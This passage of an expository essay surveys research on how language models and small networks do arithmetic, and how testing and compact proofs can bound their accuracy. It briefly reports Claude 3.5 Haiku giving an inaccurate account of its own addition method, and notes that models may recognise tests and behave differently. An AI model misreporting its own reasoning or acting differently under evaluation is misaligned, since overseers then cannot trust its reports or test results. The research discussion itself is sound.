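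Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only commercial model in this group of studies, computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. An approximate path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other path uses only the last digits, and a unit that responds to a 6 and a 9 leads to "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95.

The approximate path can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. An estimate of 88, combined with the same last digit, would give 85. A model that adds this way should occasionally make errors of exactly ten.

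The unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in unexpected contexts. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

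Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the sum again with this wording of the question and found the same two paths as before. The description is partly right, because the model does add single digits using a memorised table, but they found no step in which it carries a 1.

Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed separately during training. Anthropic compares this to people, who don't know all the details of how their own brains work. A single exchange with one model doesn't establish how often such explanations are wrong, but it does show that a sensible explanation from a model is poor evidence of the method it used.

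Lindsey and colleagues don't give a figure for how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain. Their method traces a replacement model that only approximates the original, and they say it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The swap in the journal example is therefore important because it changed the output of Claude itself.

### Carries in longer sums

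Models write long answers from left to right, so they have to anticipate carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, an open model that reads numbers one digit at a time, does this. They propose that when the model adds three 10-digit numbers, it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, the quantity is

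Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51,

and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651. But suppose that the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy. At 1.51 this makes no difference, since the nearest whole number is far away. At 0.99, a tiny upward error would produce a carry that shouldn't be there.

Wen and colleagues checked this idea against the model's errors on 10,000 sums. Off-by-one errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number and least common halfway between whole numbers. Assuming random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave the best fit, which explained 80 percent of the variation in error rates. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 2 percent of the time at Φ = 0.9, 16 percent at 0.95 and 42 percent at 0.99.

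Pushing the activations along the direction that seems to represent the carry also changed the digit the model favoured. Borderline cases needed a smaller push than secure ones.

This fits the close carries that Bie and colleagues found in leading commercial models. When a column totals 9, including any incoming carry, Φ for the next column lies between 0.9 and 1. When it totals 10, Φ lies between 1 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore exactly the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the threshold. Bie and colleagues give every close carry the same chance of error. But if Wen and colleagues are right, the lower digits matter too, and a run of columns that each total 9 would have close to an even chance of error. The studies used different models, so both could be right.

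The noise would also limit how far ahead the model can look. With three numbers, the third column to the right contributes at most 27/1000, or 0.027, to Φ, which is less than the typical error of 0.05. The model would therefore look only about two columns ahead, compared with the single column that *The Lookahead Limitation* proposed.

Wen and colleagues mainly studied the final layer and one digit position. They describe how the model represents the carry just before it writes a digit, but don't identify the components that compute the carry.

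### One mechanism or several?

These researchers have partly found the same things and given them different names. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to results with remainder 4 on division by 5 as a partial rule, while Feucht and colleagues treat it as part of the circle of 5. In Claude, the last-digit path does the same job as the circle of 10, and the approximate path does the same job as a large circle or a ruler. Differences between models can't explain the different descriptions, because the studies of the Clock and of the partial rules both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

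Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the partial rules may be fragments of their digit circuits. In a check they describe as small and exploratory, they inspected the highest-scoring neurons in Llama 3 8B and found one in the units circuit that responds to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* likewise warns that a label in the singular can suggest one self-contained mechanism where several interact.

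But the accounts conflict in places, including on how well the neurons are coordinated. A bag of independent rules might cover some sums well and others badly, with no obvious pattern, whereas a rotation should work for every pair of numbers in its range. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons for each circle pull in different directions that add up to the correct position, for example when the model works out four hours after 18:00. That is more organised than a bag of rules. But nobody has shown that this holds for every sum, and the 9-point loss in their test of layer 18 fell mostly on large numbers.

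The two accounts also disagree about the tens digit. In the transplant from 347 + 415, an approximate path would still give about 578 while the last-digit path gave 2. The combined answer should then be 582, the nearest number ending in 2, which is 4 away from 578, while 572 is 6 away. Baeumel and colleagues saw the model shift mostly towards answers like 572, which would be expected if a separate circuit fixed the tens digit. However, their result is an average over 200 cases, and in some of those both accounts would predict the same answer. It is also possible that Llama and Claude add differently.

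These figures don't show which account is better, because they measure different things against different baselines. The 0.96 for the partial-rules circuit measures the score of the correct answer on problems the model gets right. The 86 percent for Llama's addition module is accuracy with one MLP cut down and the rest of the network intact. The 75 percent for GPT-J measures how well formulas can replace selected neurons. A fairer comparison, which none of these studies makes, would use each account to predict the model's answers to the same set of new sums, including the ones it gets wrong.

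Language models most plausibly represent short numbers partly by their remainders and partly by their approximate size, and combine the two using many neurons, each sensitive to some feature of the inputs or the result. The evidence for this is good for Llama and GPT-J but weaker for Claude. Researchers do not yet know how the computation is divided among these neurons, or whether the division is the same in every model.

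### Beyond short sums

Except for the one by Wen and colleagues, these studies cover numbers of at most three or four digits, and their models are small or fairly old by current standards. Even within those limits, the explanations are missing some steps. For example, Lindsey and colleagues do not explain how a model recognises that a table or a citation calls for addition.

When numbers are long, a model that reads digits in groups of three also has to match up the right groups, add them, and pass carries from one group to the next. Wen and colleagues expect carries to be harder to isolate in these models, because each token mixes several digits. Their account doesn't cover misalignment, GPT-5's most common error. The circles and digit circuits don't explain it either, because the experiments that identified them used numbers that didn't need lining up.

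When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", it adds small numbers in many separate forward passes, and each later pass can read what the earlier ones wrote. The mechanisms above might well handle the individual steps, but the model would also have to copy the right digits, keep track of its place and use the carry it wrote down. None of these studies traces a model doing so. Text written before the answer can affect the result, but finding out whether it does would take a separate experiment. Claude's inaccurate description of 36 + 59 doesn't show whether it does, because Claude gave that description after the answer.

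## What can testing establish, and where does it stop?

A tester can measure how often a model adds correctly without knowing how it adds. If the tester draws 1,000 sums at random and the model gets 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 4 percent, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that the results of many such tests with fresh sums would average out at the true rate. A test also covers everything between the question and the answer, including the software that splits digits into tokens and any working the model writes out, which the circuit studies mostly leave aside.

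The margin of error depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the number of possible questions. With a thousand random sums, a tester can estimate the error rate on the 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers about as precisely as on the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. This gives testing a large advantage over explaining the mechanism, which gets harder as numbers get longer.

### When a model makes no errors

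If the model gets every test sum right, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. How much higher follows from a formula that Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply to aircraft computers. If a system fails on each random input with probability p, the chance that it handles n inputs in a row correctly is

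(1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this result, called the rule of three, a model that passes all n random tests has an error rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

Getting 100 out of 100 answers right puts the error rate below about 3 percent, and getting 10,000 out of 10,000 right puts it below about 0.03 percent. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. Bie and colleagues used 100 sums at each length, so a model that got all 100 right could still be getting one sum in 40 wrong at that length.

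The rule assumes that the tester draws the sums independently and from the same distribution as the sums people will later enter. It also assumes that the model, its prompt and its reasoning setting stay the same, and that the grading is correct. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and the rule doesn't cover a model that then behaves differently.

Sato's test of GPT-5.2 shows how the rule can mislead. The model got the 15,876 smallest products right before it failed on 127 × 82. The rule would put its error rate below 0.02 percent, but those products were not a random sample of a larger set.

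### Rare sums

A tester can check every pair of three-digit numbers without knowing the rule the model uses. At ten sums per second, the 810,000 pairs take less than a day. But each extra digit multiplies the number of pairs by 100. At 20 digits, testing every pair would take about 2.6 × 10^23 years even at a billion sums per second, so the tester has to sample.

Random samples are likely to miss rare cases. For example, a model might always fail when the two digits add up to 9 in each of six successive columns. In a random sum, a column's digits add up to 9 about one time in ten, so any particular six columns all do so about once in a million sums. A 20-digit sum has 15 places where such a run could start, so about 14 random sums in a million contain one, allowing for overlapping runs.

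A test of 10,000 random sums has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of these. The tester would then see a perfect score and conclude that the error rate is below 0.03 percent, or 300 in a million. That would be correct for random sums, since the actual rate is about 14 in a million, but the rate could be much higher for a user whose numbers often produce runs of nines. The tester would need about 220,000 random sums to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the model gets wrong.

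A tester can instead write these sums on purpose, by choosing a six-digit number, such as 382916, and putting 617083 underneath, so that every column sums to 9. If the model gets 300 sums of this kind right, the rule of three puts its error rate on them below about 1 percent. Collecting 300 by chance would take about 22 million random sums.

Targeted tests are therefore far more efficient, but the tester has to decide what to target. Anyone who learned to carry at school would naturally try runs of nines, which is already a guess about how the model adds. They probably wouldn't think to compare 74-digit numbers with 75-digit ones unless they knew that GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three. A tester who knew about the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku would look for answers that are off by exactly ten, and the sums most at risk of that error may not be the ones with difficult carries.

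The guess can come from looking at wrong answers instead of inspecting the weights. Bie and colleagues found both close carry errors and misalignment this way, and anyone can now write tests for them. But this only works for faults that have already appeared. Two 20-digit numbers have 40 digits between them, and countless properties of those digits might cause errors. To avoid this problem, some researchers are trying to estimate rare errors from a model's weights before one occurs.

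### One failure in a billion

Engineers knew about the limits of random testing long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. A computer that just meets this requirement runs for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

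They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fault was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the required level, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

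Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including redundant design and good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of what was needed. The safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as hard to demonstrate this way.

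Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If such a system receives one input per month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. A model that adds numbers is a bit like this, because each sum is separate, many copies of the model can run in parallel, and an ordinary computer can check the answers. To show that a model gets fewer than one random sum in a billion wrong, a tester would need about three billion correct answers in a row. At a thousand sums per second, this would take about five weeks, which would be expensive but possible if the model is good enough to pass.

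At such low error rates, however, the test itself becomes harder to trust. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and observed that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts remained about the equipment that runs the test and the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Lenient grading like that of Bie and colleagues hardly affects an error rate of 10 percent, but it could invalidate a claim that a model gets only one sum in a billion wrong.

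Littlewood and Strigini also object when readers attribute a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Most work that people give to language models has no easy and exact way to check the answers, so testing reaches its practical limit much sooner than it does for sums.

### The Pentium division bug

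In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. The processor looked up intermediate values in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion. A tester would need around 27 billion random divisions to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

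Intel calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, put it at once every 24 days. IBM assumed that users did many more divisions and that their numbers were more likely to trigger the fault than random ones. The estimates could differ this much even if the companies agreed about the fault, because an error rate depends on what people enter.

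Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, found the best-known example of the Pentium bug by working out how the processor's divider was built. He inferred the design from a handful of reported errors and used his model of it to find 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which the processor gave as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. That error is far larger than the ones Nicely had noticed. Coe had no access to Intel's design, but he could assume that its engineers had followed a known method of division, which nobody can safely assume of a trained network.

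### Same score, different method

A perfect test score doesn't show which method a network uses, even on a task as simple as addition on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network trained on this task used the Clock method, which adds by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks and found that some used a different method.

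The networks added numbers from 0 to 58 and wrapped around at 59, so 40 + 30 makes 11. The method called the Pizza starts with the same circle as the Clock, but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For most pairs, the direction of this midpoint from the centre is enough to identify the sum, as if the circle were cut into slices with an answer on each. This doesn't work when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, whatever their sum. On an ordinary clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

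The difference also appears in the scores that the networks give to each possible answer c. For numbers a and b, they are approximately

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is 2π/59 times a whole number, the frequency, which determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. But the Pizza has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs.

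At the lowest frequency, k = 2π/59, the two numbers in the sum 40 + 11 = 51 are almost opposite each other on the circle, because a − b is 29. The extra factor is |cos(29π/59)|, so the Pizza gives the correct answer a score of about 0.027, while the Clock gives it 1. The correct answer still comes first because the factor shrinks all the scores equally, but its lead over the neighbouring answers, 50 and 52, falls from about 0.006 to 0.00015. A very small disturbance could therefore put one of them ahead.

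The trained Pizza network avoided this weakness by using several circles, mainly with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. For example, when a and b differ by 26, the formula gives a factor of about 3 percent on the circle with frequency 17, but 53 and 34 percent on the other two. When Zhong and colleagues cut the network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. A Clock network cut down in the same way showed no such dependence.

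Both networks' final answers were flawless, so the researchers needed the internal scores to tell them apart. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75 percent.

The method a network learned depended on seemingly minor design choices. Networks that relied heavily on attention tended to learn the Clock, which has to multiply values from the two inputs, while those that relied on it only a little tended to learn the Pizza, which can use absolute values instead. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

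This task has only 3,481 possible questions, though, so anyone can test them all. If a network passes, its owner has a guarantee for every input without knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. The network's method matters when there are too many inputs to try, or when somebody alters the network after testing it, for example by removing parts to make it run faster. Other researchers have since used Pizza networks to see whether an explanation of how a network works can support a proof about its accuracy.

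Networks can differ in this way on other tasks too. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. They built each algorithm into 100 networks, all of which scored at least 96 percent. They then tested whether a linear transformation could turn one network's activations into another's as easily as it could when both networks used the same algorithm.

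This comparison separated all six algorithms. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The average was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The comparison indicates whether two networks are likely to use the same method, but it doesn't identify that method.

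### When the inputs change

Networks that agree on every familiar input may disagree on a new kind of input. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the test score together do not determine which of many possible networks a developer gets. In one experiment, they trained networks to assess eye scans that differed only in their random starting point. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

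In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose with strings of brackets. They trained 270 small networks to label strings as valid or invalid. The valid strings, such as (()()), were properly nested, and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could learn to check the nesting or just compare the two counts, and either rule would label all of these strings correctly. All 270 networks scored at least 99 percent on new strings of these two kinds.

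Li and colleagues then used strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. If rejecting them counts as correct, 66 networks scored 0 percent and 28 scored 90 percent or more. Another 18 apparently classified these strings by whether they began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. In some cases, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples moved a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

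More tests with familiar strings would never have revealed this. They would have lowered the rule of three's limit on the error rate for those strings, and that limit would have been correct. A single badly nested string would have been more informative, but the tester would first have had to suspect that the network was only counting.

### Predicting behaviour from the inside

Sharkey and colleagues think that accurate predictions about new situations are difficult, and "arguably impossible", without understanding a model's internals. Li and colleagues tested whether looking inside these networks could predict how they would treat the new strings. Using only familiar strings, they searched for attention heads that separated positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones so far from positions where they had not. A network that only compared totals would have no obvious need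 for such a head.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had none.

But the prediction could also be made more simply, from training settings alone, such as the number of layers. Li and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen network that followed the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The settings scored 0.95 and the attention heads 0.85, so for these networks the developer's notes were a better guide than looking inside. For combinations of settings that were missing from the data used to fit the predictions, the heads did better, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the settings. This gives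 Sharkey and colleagues' claim some support in cases that past experience doesn't cover, although a score of 0.73 still means many mistakes.

The heads also did not always help produce the rule they predicted. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns, networks with one type of head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as one would expect. Networks with another type became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. These heads seem to resemble a symptom, which can help a doctor predict the course of an illness without causing it.

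Flattening the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percent but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly related. This matters for the addition circuits because most ablation experiments on addition used short, ordinary sums, and some used only sums the model already got right. A component that appears unimportant in those experiments may be necessary for an unusual sum.

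In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct were correct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two given amounts. It was right 96 percent of the time when prices were in dollars. Accuracy fell to 91 percent when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, and to 80 percent when they added typing errors, although neither change affects the correct answer.

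Earlier research had identified which activations carry the intermediate results in this task. Huang and colleagues copied these activations from a new question into runs on questions the model had already answered correctly. If the model was handling the new question in the usual way, the answers in those runs should have changed as the known mechanism predicts. If they didn't, the researchers treated the new answer as doubtful.

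With the lira sign, this check ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 86 percent of the time, while the model's own confidence did so at most 63 percent of the time. It was the best method for eight of the ten kinds of altered input. It had no advantage over confidence on unaltered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions on law and algebra share little besides their format, so the known mechanism covers very little of what the model has to do.

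These results are encouraging, but they fall short of predicting in advance where a model will fail. Huang and colleagues' check requires running the model on the actual question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't tell a tester which kinds of question to worry about. The researchers also deliberately chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues did predict behaviour without seeing the new inputs, but they had trained hundreds of networks on a task with a few known rules. They acknowledge that such prediction would be harder with larger models and more realistic tasks.

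Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) treats mechanistic research as a useful complement to testing, but says findings about components are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. Li and colleagues' data give some reason for this doubt. A quarter of the heads of one type favoured different positions when the strings changed, so a description of those heads that was correct for the familiar strings would have been wrong for the new ones.

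*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a stricter test for explanations, in which researchers change the inputs so that the supposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail, then check whether the explanation predicts the result. Wen and colleagues' account of carries would be a good candidate for this test. It implies that a model should be close to guessing after a long run of columns that each sum to 9, but should do much better if one column near the front of the run sums to 5 instead. A tester could write a few hundred sums of each kind and record the predicted error rates before running the model.

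## Can knowledge of the mechanism be turned into a proof?

Even if an explanation correctly predicted the results of a few hundred such tests, nearly all possible sums would still be untried. A proof would cover them all. The written program for addition has a short proof that it is correct, which relies on knowing how the program works. Someone who knew how a network adds might find a similarly short proof for the network.

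Trained networks usually make some mistakes, so a proof that they are always correct is often impossible. A more realistic aim is a lower bound on accuracy:

share of all allowed inputs that the network gets right ≥ b.

Two such bounds are always available in principle. The bound b = 0 holds trivially for any network. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this is infeasible for 20-digit sums. A compact proof is much shorter than this exhaustive check and still gives a useful value of b.

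Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, build such proofs from two parts. One is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Because the argument is short compared with the calculation, they measure a proof's length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations.

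### What existing verifiers prove

Researchers already have programs that prove properties of neural networks. Most prove what Gross and colleagues call local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input leave the output unchanged. A verifier might start from a photograph of a stop sign and prove that no slight change in the brightness of its pixels will alter the network's label. This is useful if somebody might tamper with the photograph, but the proof doesn't cover other photographs. If the network mislabels the original, the proof shows only that it gives near-copies the same wrong label.

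Local robustness doesn't suit sums well, because changing 47 + 25 to 48 + 25 should change the answer. A verifier can instead allow small changes to the numbers inside the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does something like this for attention. It takes an observation about one input, such as which tokens receive the most attention, and proves that it holds for all disturbances within a limited range around that input. But 48 + 25 may well be outside the range around 47 + 25, so a proof about one sum may not cover the other.

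Other researchers prove bounds that do apply to all inputs, but these usually limit how badly networks trained in a certain way are likely to do, whereas a buyer wants to know about one particular network.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues chose a task simpler than addition. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The researchers stopped at four numbers because this was the longest list for which they could run every input and compare their proofs with the true accuracy.

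The networks are tiny, each with a single layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. On average, the networks got 99.92 percent of all inputs right.

They inspected one network closely, then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, almost regardless of the order of the list. The head then copies what it attends to by raising each number's score in proportion to the attention on it.

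In the list 12, 40, 41, 7, the 41 gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 40 gets nearly all the rest. Copying a number raises its score by about 22 points relative to the average of the other scores, so 41 beats 40 by about 12 points. In the list 40, 40, 40, 41, which is much harder, the three 40s together get 47 percent of the attention, and the lead of 41 shrinks to about 1.5 points. The last number also affects the scores directly, without going through the attention head, typically shifting a score by about 2.5 points. These figures are averages, but they suggest that errors are most likely when several numbers are just below the largest.

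Copying also fails for numbers up to about 6. This hardly affects the accuracy, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 percent of lists.

### A proof with fewer cases

The most accurate of the shorter proofs relies on the network handling each number in the list almost separately. For the list 12, 30, 41, 7, the right answer is 41. Before the network scales its attention weights to add up to 1, each number contributes its own term to 41's lead over any wrong answer. The scaling divides all the terms by the same positive number, so it can't change which answer scores highest.

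With the 41 and the final 7 fixed, the total for 12, 30, 41, 7 is exactly halfway between the totals for 12, 12, 41, 7 and 30, 30, 41, 7, apart from small effects of position. If both totals are positive, the one in the middle is too. So if the network gets the two simpler lists right, it must also get 12, 30, 41, 7 right, and nobody has to run it on that list.

A proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It handles position by assuming the order that is worst for the network. The number of cases is now on the order of 64^3 instead of 64^4, which is why Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. It also computes the network's main tables once and reuses them, so each case takes much less computation to check.

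The proof gives a lower bound of 95.3 percent for a network whose true accuracy is 99.92 percent. The bound is lower because the proof excludes some lists that the network may get right. For example, if the network fails on 40, 40, 41, 7, the proof can't cover 12, 40, 41, 7 either, although the second list is easier.

Shorter proofs must avoid checking every combination of three numbers, which requires using more of the mechanism. Since the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, a proof can treat them as one group and assume that the list contains the most harmful ones. It can also find the most harmful last number without considering the rest of the list. The researchers tried 100 variations on this idea, bringing the total to 102 proof strategies. The main results, averaged over the 151 networks, were as follows.

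| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than a proof that runs every input, and it loses fewer than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses a further 25 points.

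The averaging trick in the table avoids an easy mistake in finding worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and z − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is always z, so its minimum is 0. But minimizing each part separately gives 0 for the first, with y = 0, and −63 for the second, with y = 63. The resulting bound of −63 is valid but useless, because it assumes two different values of y at once. The trick averages the second part over z, which gives 0.5 − y, and moves this average into the first part. The parts are then 0.5 and z − 0.5, and their minimums add up to 0, so the bound is exact here. In the real proof, the trick roughly doubled the accuracy that the researchers could prove, with almost no extra computation.

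### Why shorter proofs prove less

Most circuit studies test an explanation by fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. A proof has to assume instead that these unexplained parts take the worst possible values, because it must hold even for an input on which they do.

The bound a proof can give becomes very loose when many small unexplained errors combine. Suppose that 100 unexplained terms each shift a score by 0.1, some up and some down. If their directions are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total shift will typically be about 1. But unless somebody can show why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a shift of 10.

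Gross and colleagues found that one simple pattern, in which attention scores rise steadily with the size of the number, accounts for nearly everything in these networks' 64-by-64 table of scores. It is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern. The network produces this table by multiplying several smaller tables together. Replacing the finished table with the simple pattern introduces only a small error. But when the researchers instead simplified each of the smaller tables and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the error in the finished table was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

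They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, that would limit the whole approach, since every layer passes its errors on to the next. A network with one layer and no MLP is about the most favourable case for this approach.

The same difficulty would arise with the addition circuits in language models. The 28 neurons that do much of Llama's addition depend on the other layers running normally. A proof based on those neurons would have to assume the worst about everything else in the model, and would probably give a bound close to zero.

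### What an explanation contributes

A wrong explanation can't produce a false bound in these proofs, because the argument holds for any network of the same design, whatever mechanism it has learned. If the researchers had misunderstood how their networks find the largest number, the calculation would have returned a bound that was low but still true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore describe compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations from other methods. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy from a short calculation, although shortening the calculation tends to loosen the bound. In the max-of-four networks, proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern tended to give higher bounds when the attention scores followed that pattern more closely. In the group of proofs where this relationship was clearest, it accounted for about 41 percent of the variation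 in the bound between networks.

Gross and colleagues also count the unexplained values that a proof still has to look up. Running every input treats the network as a table of about a billion unexplained numbers, one score for each possible answer to each of the 16.8 million lists. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 unexplained, and the sub-cubic one about 8,000. By this measure, shorter proofs draw on more understanding of the network, but they prove less because an explanation that leaves out detail loses some accuracy.

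### Proof compared with testing

The cubic proof also works for longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 10^21 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and showed an average accuracy of at least 88.4 percent.

A random test can reach a similar figure far more easily. About 25 correct answers in a row are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a network's accuracy is above 88.4 percent. Sampling also suggests that the true accuracy of these networks is about 99.5 percent. For someone who only wants to know the accuracy on random lists, the proof takes much more work and gives a worse answer.

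The proof is more useful to someone whose inputs aren't random. It divides the possible lists into groups and bounds the accuracy on each group, so Gross and colleagues can adapt the bound to any mixture of valid inputs. However rare the lists in a passing group were in training, the user has a guarantee for them that no random test can provide.

But the remaining groups may contain a serious fault. For lists of four numbers, a bound of 95.3 percent leaves nearly 790,000 lists without a guarantee. The network gets most of them right, but a user who mostly enters lists like 40, 40, 40, 41 might have no guarantee for any of their inputs. A tighter bound would therefore help users with unusual inputs the most.

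Strictly speaking, the proof also has a gap, because it assumes exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the effect of rounding, but they leave that to future work.

### Addition as the area under a curve

Max-of-four networks have no MLP, but much of the adding in language models seems to happen in the MLPs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a compact description of an MLP in networks that add on a clock face with 59 numbers. These networks, called Pizza networks, start by finding the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle.

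The direction of that midpoint is half the angle of the sum, so the MLP has to double it. Zhong and colleagues had already run every input and established that it does, but they had not explained how 512 neurons double an angle when each one only replaces negative values with zero.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in its preferred direction, and inactive when the midpoint is more than a quarter turn away. It then adds to the score of every possible answer c, by an amount that depends on twice its angle. Written out for inputs a and b, a neuron's contribution is proportional to

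ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ),

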